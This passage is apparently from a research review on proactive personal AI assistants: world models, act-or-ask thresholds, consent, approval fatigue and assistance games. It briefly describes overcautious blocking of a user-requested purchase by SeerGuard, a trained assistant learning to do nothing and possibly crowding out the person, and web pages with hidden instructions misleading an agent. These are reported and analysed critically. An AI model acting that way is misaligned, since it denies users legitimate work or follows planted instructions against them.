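If an assistant can reverse its actions, it may do better to try them than to simulate them. Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that explored websites by clicking through them and going back when a path failed. On copies of websites that the researchers could reset, the exploring agent completed 26.2 per cent of tasks and WebDreamer about 23 per cent, but exploring took four to five times as long. Gu and colleagues could not run the exploring agent on real websites at all, because they could not reset a site after an action such as placing an order. Guan and colleagues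 note that even in office software, the undo function is limited and depends on the situation.

Simulation is therefore most useful just before an action with permanent effects. Compounding error matters less there, because the assistant has already carried out the earlier steps and needs to predict only the next one. Even an imperfect prediction can help. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 bookings an assistant is about to confirm are wrong. A simulation detects 8 of these but also raises a false alarm for 5 of the 90 correct ones. If the assistant checks with the user after every alarm, it asks 13 questions and makes 2 permanent mistakes instead of 10. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong booking does.

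SeerGuard applies this idea to phones. It first rejects requests that are plainly harmful. For the rest, a world model uses the current screen to predict the likely result of each action in words, then labels it safe or unsafe before the agent acts. This second check is necessary because many risks aren't apparent from the request. "Share the first image in the album" sounds harmless, but the image might be a passport scan. Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard with several agents on phone tasks, some of them dangerous. For an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, SeerGuard raised a score that rewards both refusing dangerous actions and completing harmless tasks from 0.191 to 0.596. It also lowered a penalty score, which counts harmful actions as worse than unnecessary refusals, from 0.347 to 0.135.

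One weakness of this approach is that a correct prediction of an action's result doesn't show what the user has agreed to. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, the user asks the agent to open Amazon and buy a white T-shirt. The agent proposes to click the checkout button, and the predicted result is the payment page. The action is labelled "unsafe" because the payment would be unauthorised, even though the user asked for a purchase and would normally confirm it on that page. SeerGuard also ends the task when it finds an action unsafe. A personal assistant could instead show its user the predicted result and ask whether to continue.

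### The personal world model

When an older person misses a dose of medication, a reminder will help only if they forgot. They may instead be confused, have side effects or have decided to stop. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that an assistant needs to model the person as well as the software or devices it operates.

They define a personal world model as a "purpose-bounded, individual-specific event-dynamics model". "Purpose-bounded" means that it covers only what a certain kind of help requires and does not try to copy the whole person. "Event dynamics" means that it predicts how the person's condition and the events in their life will develop. In simplified notation, it estimates

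P(future states, events, outcomes | history, present state, context, goals, scenario)

This differs from an ordinary forecast because it depends on a scenario, which specifies what the user might decide, what the assistant might do and what might change around them. For the moved flight, in one scenario the assistant books the 20:00 flight and tells the user afterwards. In another, it proposes the flight and waits, and in a third it does nothing until the evening. For each scenario, the model should return probabilities for events such as a cancellation, and for outcomes such as whether the user is rested on Friday. The probabilities should be calibrated, and the model should revise them when the user's actual reactions show they were wrong.

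The model only predicts. A separate policy chooses what to do from the actions that satisfy limits on consent, safety and reversibility. The options must always include doing nothing, asking the person, and referring them to someone else. Ding and colleagues also insist on distinguishing observations, events, inferred states and predictions. For example, a raised heart rate is an observation, a raised heart rate that is slow to fall after exercise is an event, possible fatigue is an inferred state, and slower recovery if the person carries on is a prediction. None of these gives the assistant permission to interrupt the workout.

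A profile, a memory store and a simulated user all contain information about a person, but they serve different purposes. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model given a description of someone, that plays the user's part in a conversation or test.

| | What it offers in the flight example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The user prefers to be home in the evening | Ask whether the description is accurate |
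| Memory store | In March, the user turned down a late flight | Check whether the record is correct and easy to find |
| Simulated user | A believable reply to the proposed 20:00 flight | Judge whether the reply is consistent and plausible |
| Personal world model | The probability that this user will cancel, with and without being asked first | Compare predictions with what this user does in each case |

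A language model could produce the content of all four, so they differ in what each must get right. A simulated user can be useful for testing an assistant even if no real person would react exactly as it does. But if a personal world model is wrong about how a real person will react, somebody may miss a meeting or a dose of medicine.

A single person produces too little data to train a personal world model from scratch. Ding and colleagues would start from patterns found in many people and adapt a few parts to the individual. They also expect to need separate models for different periods, for instance one for tiredness in the next hour and another for habits over several months. Beyond several months, they would offer scenarios instead of forecasts. They have proposed this kind of model but not trained one, and they say its accuracy would have to be established separately for each purpose,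 period and group of people.

### What researchers have proposed and what they have tested

Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Oriented World Model*, adopt the division between a model that predicts and a policy that chooses, and add an explanation of how the model should improve with experience. It should start from its previous prediction and correct it with new observations. If it keeps making the same kind of error, it should revise its assumptions about how the person changes.

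The main example is a hypothetical badminton player who hesitates whenever the coach speeds up the exercise. A record of the player's usual level would show only that today's movements are worse than normal. A record of how earlier sessions unfolded might show that the hesitation usually fades after a few repetitions, in which case the assistant can leave the player alone. Two people can have the same usual level and still differ in how quickly they tire or recover.

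Hou and colleagues state that their examples are not evidence of better predictions or better help, and they propose experiments to test for both. The first would compare four predictors: one that uses only information about people in general, one that also uses this person's usual level, one that uses how this person tends to change, and one that keeps learning. Each comparison would show whether the extra personal information is worth collecting. A further experiment would test whether people get closer to their own goals when an assistant uses the predictions, since a more accurate forecast may not change what the assistant does.

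*See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports test results for a retail assistant. A model describes a few video frames of a customer in a shop and infers what the customer wants. It then predicts the consequences of five actions: greeting the customer, asking a question, giving information, recommending a product and staying silent. It compares these predictions to choose an action. If a customer is going back and forth between two products, a recommendation may come too early, while silence leaves the customer free to compare them.

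On 509 test cases, the system chose the preferred action 63.7 per cent of the time. Without the predicted consequences, it did so 45.4 per cent of the time, though part of this drop may be because the system had learned to choose with those predictions available. Removing only the prediction for silence, while still allowing the system to stay silent, lowered the score to 47.9 per cent. This suggests that an assistant needs to predict what will happen if it does nothing, not just have the option of doing nothing. Two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher than the full system, at 69.0 and 69.7 per cent.

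The larger limitation is that the training and test cases are synthetic. The researchers drew up rules from material on retail and consumer behaviour, used language models to help apply them, and had sales experts review the results. The "consequences" are therefore what should happen according to these rules. Nobody observed customers after an assistant had spoken to them or left them alone. The model also has no data on a customer's history, so it predicts how a typical customer behaves and is not a personal world model in Ding and colleagues' sense. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a customer who seems more likely to buy is not necessarily better off.

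### How faithfully a language model can imitate one person

The results for LongNAP and Act2Intention suggest that language models are better at predicting the outline of what a particular person will do than the details. A personal world model must also predict how a person's behaviour changes when the assistant's behaviour changes, which neither test measures.

The household robots in Patel and Chernova's tests scored lower once they acted on their predictions, which suggests that predicting the effects of an action is a different skill. In a game, AssistanceZero plans with a learned predictor of a human partner's actions, but a person can react in far fewer ways there than in working life.

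A fair test of a simulated user would report how far its accuracy improves on a simple rule and how close it comes to the person's own consistency. Suppose a user has turned down eight of ten late flights. A simulation that always predicts a refusal will be right 80 per cent of the time, but it will miss the two exceptions, which are the cases where an assistant could be useful. People are also not entirely consistent. If the same user, asked twice about the same flight, gives the same answer nine times out of ten, a simulation that does not match one of those answers may not be wrong about the person.

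Using one language model to test another can hide errors. Coco's score with invented personas, for example, measures how well it learned the judging model's idea of each persona. If both models share a mistaken view of people, such as that a stressed person always welcomes advice, the mistake will raise Coco's score. An accurate simulation of a person could also be used to manipulate them, because anyone with access to it could try out messages until they found one likely to sway the person.

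### Why logs mislead about reminders

An assistant that has worked with someone for a year has a long record of what it did and how the person responded. The assistant's reasons for acting as it did can distort a personal world model trained on that record.

A hypothetical assistant sends reminders only on bad days, when its user is tired or overloaded. The user misses 40 per cent of tasks on those days, but would miss 60 per cent without the reminders. On good days, the user gets no reminders and misses 10 per cent.

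| | With reminders | Without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Bad days | 40% missed | 60% missed, but this never occurs in the log |
| Good days | Never occurs, so unknown | 10% missed |

On the days when the assistant sends reminders, they prevent 20 missed tasks in every hundred. But they appear to cause 30 more missed tasks in every hundred in a raw comparison of the log, because the user misses 40 per cent of tasks with reminders and 10 per cent without them.

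Acting on the raw comparison would harm the user. If half of all days are bad and each day has the same number of tasks, the user currently misses 25 per cent of tasks overall. An assistant that learned from the log to stop sending reminders would raise this to 35 per cent.

Causal inference has a notation for the difference. P(missed | reminder) is the share of tasks missed on days when the assistant sent a reminder. P(missed | do(reminder)) is the share that would be missed if it sent a reminder regardless of what the day was like. A personal world model needs the second quantity because the assistant is deciding what to do. As Ding and colleagues stress, writing "do" in a formula does not remove the distortion from the data.

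The usual remedy is to compare similar days, in this case bad days with and without reminders, but the log contains no bad days without reminders. If the notification service had failed on some bad days for unrelated reasons, those days would provide the missing comparison. Without such days, even another ten years of the same log would not show the reminders' effect, and any estimate would have to rest on an assumption.

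Real logs are harder to interpret because the assistant may have judged the day from clues it did not record, such as short replies in the morning. The user also decides which reminders to open, and may open more of them when already motivated. Hou and colleagues add that an assistant that keeps offering the same few kinds of help will learn a lot about them and almost nothing about the alternatives. They recommend separately recording what the assistant proposed, how the person responded, what the person did next and how it turned out. This would distinguish ignored reminders from ones that failed, but it would not solve the problem of the bad days.

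### Experiments that would correct the error, and the consent they need

The direct way to fill the empty cell is to withhold reminders on some bad days, which the assistant could choose by tossing a virtual coin each bad day. Because the toss doesn't depend on how tired the user is, the two groups of days will be alike on average, and the difference in missed tasks between them will show the effect of the reminders. In this example, the user would miss about 60 per cent of tasks on one group of days and 40 per cent on the other.

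In a micro-randomised trial, an app makes such a random choice many times for each of many participants. Hou and colleagues suggest this design because it can show the short-term effect of a kind of help and how that effect varies with time and circumstances. Its results are mainly averages over people, and this user may respond differently. An N-of-1 study, which Ding and colleagues also recommend, repeatedly compares conditions within one person, for example by alternating weeks with and without reminders.

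Learning about a single person takes a long time. Suppose the user has two bad days a week, with one task on each. After 100 bad days, split evenly by the coin, the measured benefit might be 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 19. Those 100 days take almost a year, and by then the user may have a new job or have grown used to the reminders. A reminder on Monday can also affect what the user remembers on Tuesday, which makes the comparison less clear. It therefore makes sense to start with the average effect from a large trial and adjust it gradually using the individual's results. Even a perfect experiment would only give the probability that the user does a task after a reminder on that kind of day, not whether they would have done a particular missed task if reminded.

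A user who asks for reminders has not agreed to have some of them withheld at random. Before the experiment starts, the assistant should explain that it will sometimes withhold help it expects to be useful, and say for how long, for which tasks and what it will record. The user should be able to exclude tasks, and to stop the experiment at any time without losing the ordinary reminders. The assistant should not treat agreement to a trial of reminders as permission to experiment with the user's mood or spending, or to share the results with an employer or insurer.

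An assistant should not run some experiments even if the user has agreed to experiments in general. It can harmlessly withhold reminders to water the plants, but doing the same with heart medication could be fatal. Ding and colleagues rule out unrestricted experiments in high-risk systems solely to improve the model. For medication, a safer design would keep every reminder and vary only the wording or the time within limits set by a clinician.

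The assistant's experiments may also involve other people. In the flight example, the assistant might test whether the client accepts a new meeting time more readily after a phone call or an e-mail. The user can consent to experiments with their own reminders, but cannot consent for the client.

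## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has estimated what its user wants and predicted what rebooking the flight would do still has to decide whether to rebook it, ask first or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want the rebooking and how bad each possible mistake would be. The standard way to calculate this comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which applied it to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the program can start the next step.

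### Two thresholds

Horvitz begins with four outcomes. The program acts or does not act, and the user either wants the action or does not. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities (EU) are

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(silence) = p × u(silence, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silence, unwanted)

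The program should act when the first number is larger. The two are equal at

p* = C / (B + C)

B is how much better acting is than staying silent if the user wants the action, and C is how much worse acting is if the user does not want it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wanted rebooking is worth 10 and silence is worth 0. An unwanted rebooking is worth −40, because it uses up the free change and the user has to pay to reverse it. If p is the probability that the user wants the rebooking, the expected value of acting is 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, which is positive only if p is above 0.80.

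Horvitz adds asking as a third option. Suppose a question takes attention worth 1 to the user, whatever the answer. The assistant rebooks the flight if the user says yes and leaves it alone if the user says no, so asking is worth 10p − 1. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.10. Acting is better than asking only when 50p − 40 is greater than 10p − 1, that is, when p is above 0.975. Between these two thresholds, the assistant should ask. The answer is most valuable at p = 0.80, where acting and silence are both worth 0 and asking is worth 7.

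If q is the burden of a question, the assistant should ask when the probability that the user wants the action is between q/B and 1 − q/C, and act unasked when it is higher. The benefit B does not affect the upper threshold, because an assistant that asks still gets the benefit after a "yes". Two actions that would do the same harm when unwanted therefore have the same threshold for acting unasked, even if one is much more useful. If the harm of an unwanted rebooking were only 4, perhaps because the airline allowed unlimited free changes, the assistant could act unasked above 0.75. If the burden of a question were more than 8 in the original example, asking would never be the best option.

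The calculation assumes that users always answer correctly. If they answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, the assistant should ask between 0.26 and 0.96 and act without asking above 0.96.

### How the assumed β changes the decision

The assistant's belief about the moved flight depended on β, which sets how reliably it assumes the user's actions fit their goal. The table applies the thresholds to the beliefs for different values of β.

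| What the user does | Assumed β | p | Choice if an unwanted rebooking costs 40 | Choice if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches once for later flights | 2 | 0.88 | Ask | Act |
| | 0.5 | 0.62 | Ask | Ask |
| Searches twice | 2 | 0.98 | Act | Act |
| | 0.5 | 0.73 | Ask | Ask |
| Searches once, then writes "Can you find another time?" | 2 | 0.71 | Ask | Ask |
| | 0.5 | 0.35 | Ask | Ask |

After two searches, an assistant that assumes β = 2 rebooks without asking. If the user actually clicks around as loosely as β = 0.5 implies, rebooking is worth −3.4 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 6.3. If β = 2 is correct and the assistant asks anyway, it loses only about 0.3. An assistant that doesn't know how deliberately its user acts should therefore ask. Giving the two values of β equal weight leads to the same choice, since p is then 0.88 after two searches.

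The table also assumes that a user who wants to change the flight wants the one at 20:00. If one in ten of these users would rather fly the next morning, p falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and the assistant should ask even with β = 2.

### Costs that depend on the moment

LookOut estimated p each time the user opened an e-mail. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the result, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set the utilities themselves or just choose the two thresholds.

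Even when LookOut acted unasked, it only drafted an appointment for the user to edit and save, so a wrong guess did little harm. If it could not identify an exact time, it showed the most likely week. Horvitz recommends that any uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. In the flight example, the assistant could select the 20:00 flight, fill in the form and leave the last click to the user. This saves the user most of the work and keeps the free change.

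The utilities also change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because silence is then worse. Suppose the last seats on the 20:00 flight are selling fast, so that silence has a utility of −10 if the user wants one. The assistant should now ask above p = 0.05, but the threshold for acting unasked is still 0.975, because a quick question would also secure the seat. Urgency justifies acting unasked only if the user cannot answer in time, in which case acting is better than silence above p = 0.67. After one search, an assistant with β = 2 would then book the flight and one with β = 0.5 would not.

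An assistant can also wait for a better moment to offer help. Horvitz measured how long several LookOut users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user did not respond to an offer, LookOut apologised and withdrew it. How long it waited before doing so depended on how likely the user was to want help. LookOut did not treat silence as consent, unlike the agents that recorded ignored proposals as confirmed facts about the user.

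### When the confidences or costs are wrong

Gumbo, the assistant built on the General User Model, similarly makes a suggestion only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption of interrupting the user. Most of its suggestions are closer to LookOut's questions than to LookOut's actions, because the user can ignore them. Participants gave only a quarter of the suggestions one of the top two ratings, but that could be enough. If a good suggestion helps the user ten times as much as an interruption disrupts them, one good suggestion in ten makes up for the interruptions.

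The rule gives poor results if the probabilities are not calibrated. If an assistant assigns a probability of 0.98 to rebookings that users want only 85 per cent of the time, it acts without asking and gets 2.5 on average instead of the 7.5 it would get by asking. Underconfidence, which was the more common error in Gumbo's test, does less damage in this example. If users want 99 per cent of the rebookings to which the assistant assigns 0.90, it asks needlessly and loses 0.6 on average. Severe underconfidence is worse, because the assistant then says nothing about problems the user would want to know about.

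A threshold of 0.975 also requires more evidence than most tests of personal assistants provide. To be reasonably sure that at most 2.5 per cent of an assistant's most confident judgements are wrong, a tester would need to check about 120 of them and find no errors. The e-mail study of the General User Model probably included only about 18 statements with the highest confidence. Those confidence scores were also for statements about the user, not for whether the user wanted help. An assistant can assign high confidence to the statement that its user has received a wedding invitation and still have little evidence about whether the user wants help finding a suit.

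The harms are harder to check, because nobody can look up how much an unwanted rebooking would harm a particular person. If the assistant assumes a harm of 4 when the true harm is 40, it starts acting unasked at p = 0.75, where acting is actually worth −2.5 and asking is worth 6.5. If it assumes 40 when the true harm is 4, it asks too often, but never loses more on a decision than the inconvenience of one question. For a single decision, overestimating the harm is therefore safer. Over a year, however, the extra questions add up, and users may stop reading them.

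### What tests of proactive assistants measure

The main test of the desktop assistant Coco used F1, which depends on the number of wanted offers (hits), unwanted offers (false alarms) and occasions when the user wanted help but got none (misses):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 penalizes a false alarm and a miss equally, although one may do much more harm than the other. Suppose users want a rebooking in 50 of 100 test cases. One assistant rebooks in 40 cases and is right in 30 of them. A more cautious one rebooks in 20 cases and is always right. The first has the higher F1 (0.67 against 0.57). But if each wanted rebooking gains 10 points and each unwanted one loses 40, the first assistant totals −100 points and the second 200. If an unwanted rebooking loses only 4 points, the first has the higher total, 260. A developer who picks the assistant with the higher F1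 could therefore pick one that does more harm than good.

Coco's learned rules improved its F1 but raised its false-alarm rate from about 5 to 25 per cent. For a user who needs nothing at 70 of 100 moments, that means about 17 unwanted offers instead of 3. If each unwanted offer does 1 unit of harm and each wanted offer brings 10 units of benefit, the increase is easily worthwhile. But with these values, offering help is worthwhile whenever the chance that the user wants it is above about 10 per cent. This user wants help 30 per cent of the time, so the assistant should offer it at every moment, which few people would put up with. The calculation wrongly treats every interruption as equally annoying, when the fiftieth offer of the day is surely more annoying than the first.

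Failing to notice when a user needs help is just as much of a problem. Models that watched the GUIDE recordings of novices at work were wrong almost half the time about whether and how the user needed help. Staying silent also has consequences, and the retail assistant made worse choices when it could not predict them.

A test of whether a model asks when it should can also easily mislead. If every request is ambiguous, a model that always asks gets full marks. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of remembered proposals by giving credit only when an assistant both acted on an accepted proposal and asked about an ignored one. The assistants seldom did both, because asking at the right time depends on knowing what the user has agreed to, and better recall of facts did not provide that knowledge.

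### How dots, Muse and Duet limit what the assistant does

Companies let their assistants take some actions freely, require approval for others and bar a few altogether. They do not publish a probability threshold for each action, but these rules can work like rough thresholds. Barring an action makes sense if an error would be so harmful that no realistic level of confidence could justify the risk, and allowing it freely makes sense if errors would do little harm.

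Users of OpenAI's dots largely set these limits themselves. They choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. When the company extended dots to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December 2026, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gave the example of a dot noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps similarly distinguish between reading information and changing it. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs approval for both, while another setting lets it read without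 asking.

Since 2 December, a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the AI model does not see the password when the dot uses the password manager 1Password. But approving a login is different from approving a booking. If the user lets a dot sign in to the airline's website to look for seats, the same session may also let it use up the free change. A rule or check on the booking itself would have to prevent that.

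Claude Duet relies on an automatic classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reports that the classifier approves the agent's actions, checks messages for leaks of sensitive information and has Duet ask the user before important actions. The classifier has to recognise which actions are important. If it checked only for payments, it would miss a free rebooking that the user would have to pay to undo.

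Anthropic publishes a more specific list for Claude in Chrome, its agent for web browsers. The agent cannot make purchases, create accounts, trade securities or permanently delete files, according to Anthropic's permissions guide. It needs approval to download a file, enter potentially sensitive information or grant an authorisation, even on websites where the user has chosen to always allow actions. Dotson reports that the same framework for trustworthy agents guides both products, but Duet may have a different list. A fixed list is easy to understand and does not depend on the model's confidence, but it applies the same rule to a $5 purchase and a $5,000 one, and may miss harmful actions that fit none of its categories.

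Going by Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), Meta's Muse also needs permission to act on its suggestions. He says the new assistants monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, send reminders and sometimes offer to take actions. Some early users already let their agents carry out certain tasks automatically. Muse also has a Feed, which helps people who don't know what to ask for. A suggestion in a feed should interrupt less than a notification, although Siegler finds direct nudges far more powerful. Limits on acting without permission matter at Muse's scale even if errors are rare. Shao reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October, and that about a quarter used it on any given day. If one in a thousand daily users got an unwanted action, there would be about 2,500 a day.

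The companies acknowledge that their assistants will make mistakes. Dotson reports that Duet may misread an e-mail thread, and so mistake what the user wants, or misjudge what is urgent, and so mistake how much harm a delay would do. Duet also checks connected accounts only every few hours, so it may find the airline's notice after the last seat has gone. Anthropic warns that Claude in Chrome may take unintended actions across a website where the user has given it standing permission to act. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI concedes that its safeguards cannot fully prevent a web page with hidden instructions from misleading a dot.

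### Approval fatigue

Every approval rule depends on the user reading the request. People who receive many requests may develop approval fatigue and start approving them by reflex or turn them off. The clearest evidence comes from programmers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent approval requests frustrate users of OpenAI's coding agent and lead them to switch to a mode with no enforced limits. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no measured rate of switching. Programmers also approve many small technical steps, whereas a personal assistant may ask less often but about more varied matters.

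Early impressions of personal assistants are better. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, writes that his dot started with little access and asked for more as its tasks required. The requests "felt natural" and did not annoy him. Siegler thinks both Muse and dots strike a good balance, but expects users to switch off an assistant that is too proactive. Voorhees and Siegler are technology writers who had used these products for at most a few weeks, so their experience is little evidence of how carefully ordinary users will read requests after receiving hundreds of them.

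Horvitz's calculation can show how much inattention matters. Suppose a tired user approves half of all unwanted rebookings without noticing. Asking is then worth

10p − 0.5 × 40 × (1 − p) − 1 = 30p − 21

The assistant should now ask only above p = 0.70, compared with 0.10 for an attentive user. After one flight search with β = 0.5, p is 0.62. Asking would be worth 5.2 with an attentive user but now has negative value, so the assistant should stay silent. The threshold for acting without asking also falls, from 0.975 to 0.95, because the user's approval provides less protection.

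Each unnecessary question can therefore make later questions less useful, an effect that the original figure of 1 leaves out. An assistant can limit this effect by taking easily reversible steps without asking, collecting minor suggestions in a daily summary and asking separately about actions that are hard to undo. The request should state the consequence, such as "this uses your only free change", because a user who sees only "Allow" has little reason to stop and think.

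A high approval rate does not show that these measures are working. A user who reads 100 requests carefully and agrees with 99 leaves the same record as one who approves 99 without reading. To tell them apart, a developer could look at how often users later reverse actions they approved. This would still miss mistakes that nobody notices, such as using up a free change that the user did not end up needing again.

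## Joining memory, prediction and goal inference in one system

A personal assistant has to use its memory, predictions and estimate of the user's goal in the same decision. The most precise account of how to combine them is the assistance game, which treats the person and the assistant as two players who share one reward. Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture of separate learned modules. Most products use a simpler method, passing text between the parts for a language model to interpret.

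### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a user who picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees everything the user does but not the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the user a full player in a game, who may also act to teach the assistant. The game has the following elements.

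| Symbol | Meaning | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Bookings, seats left, the meeting, the free change |
| A_H, A_R | Actions open to the person and the assistant | Searching or moving the meeting; asking, rebooking or waiting |
| T | Probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions | Whether a rebooking uses up the free change |
| Θ | Possible goals, one of which (θ) is the true one | Keep the meeting, or be home early |
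| R | Shared reward, which depends on θ | How good the outcome is for this user |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities of states and goals | Both goals equally likely |
| γ | Discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | How much less a benefit next week counts |

Both players try to maximise the same expected return:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here hₜ is the person's action at step t and aₜ is the assistant's. The policies π_H and π_R are the rules by which the person and the assistant choose actions, and E is the average over goals, starting states and chance events. The assistant's estimate of θ can change, but its objective stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should learn from someone's morning routine that the person wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

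If π_H is fixed, we know how the person would act for each possible goal. The person is then part of the assistant's environment, and the game becomes a POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees only s in this pair, and its observations are the person's actions. After each action, it updates its belief about θ by inverse planning, using π_H as its model of how the person chooses.

The assistant's policy depends on the whole history of states and actions, which serves as its memory, because the only clue to the goal may have come many steps before the present state. The airline's website, for example, looks the same whether or not the user searched for later flights this morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies can be based on the present state and the assistant's belief about θ alone. In practice, that holds only as long as the list of goals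 and the model of the person are right. If a developer adds a goal to the list later, the assistant needs the raw history to work out how likely that goal is.

Fixing the person's policy also leaves out the way people change their behaviour when they are teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the person is working efficiently, as they would alone. After seeing two paperclips, its mean estimate of θ is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

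Fern and colleagues prove that solving these games exactly is PSPACE-complete even with a fixed user and fully predictable actions, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. If the user is competent and unwanted help does no harm, a simple rule that looks only one step ahead loses little compared with an assistant that knows the goal, and the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. This guarantee would not cover an unwanted rebooking, which does harm. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study games in which both players learn over many rounds. They give efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

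### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. An action earns one point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses one if it takes the building further away.

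Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The reward was too noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing blocks tends to go wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

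AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and aim of its game, but the assistant is not told what the finished house should look like or what the person will do next. The new network therefore has four outputs. Two, as in AlphaZero, suggest actions and estimate future reward. The other two give the probabilities of each block type at each place in the finished house and of each action the person might take next.

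To choose an action, the program runs many simulations. In each, it picks a promising action for itself, draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities and works out the resulting state. It doesn't know the true reward, so it averages over the houses it considers possible. If a stone belongs in a certain place with probability 0.7, putting one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Below a probability of 0.5 the value is negative, so the assistant has a reason to wait for more evidence. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program uses the result to revise its estimates for the earlier steps. Training then moves the network's suggested actions towards those the search favoured, and its predictions towards the true house and the person's actual moves.

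Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses, with a program that imitates human players in the role of the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had apparently learned what the search provided. A separate comparison showed that memory was essential. The full version built 25 per cent of the house, while a version that could not carry information from one step to the next contributed nothing overall.

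The assistants' performance also depended on the human model used to train them. Models that pursue the reward almost optimally, including one close to Boltzmann-rational, built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other human models. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

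Sixteen people then each built an assigned house several times, alone and with different helpers. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

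This is good evidence that an assistant can plan with a very uncertain goal, but the task leaves out much of what makes personal assistance difficult. All the houses came from one collection, so training could show the assistant what kinds of goal to expect. The plan stayed the same until the house was finished, and the reward for each plan was known exactly. Nobody can write down a similar family of goals for a person's working life, and the user may also change their mind partway through a task. Mistakes can be harder to undo as well. A misplaced block loses one point and takes one more action to remove, whereas one wrong change to a ticket uses up the free change.

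### LeCun's modules

LeCun made his proposal in a 2022 position paper. *ARYA* (2026) lists its six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, short-term memory and a configurator. Perception estimates the current state, the actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the resulting states. The cost module evaluates those states, and the system looks for actions that keep the expected cost low. The world model should predict an abstract summary of the next state rather than its pixels.

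*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that the cost module combines a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which stands for basic needs such as avoiding pain, with a trainable critic that predicts what that cost will be later. Short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

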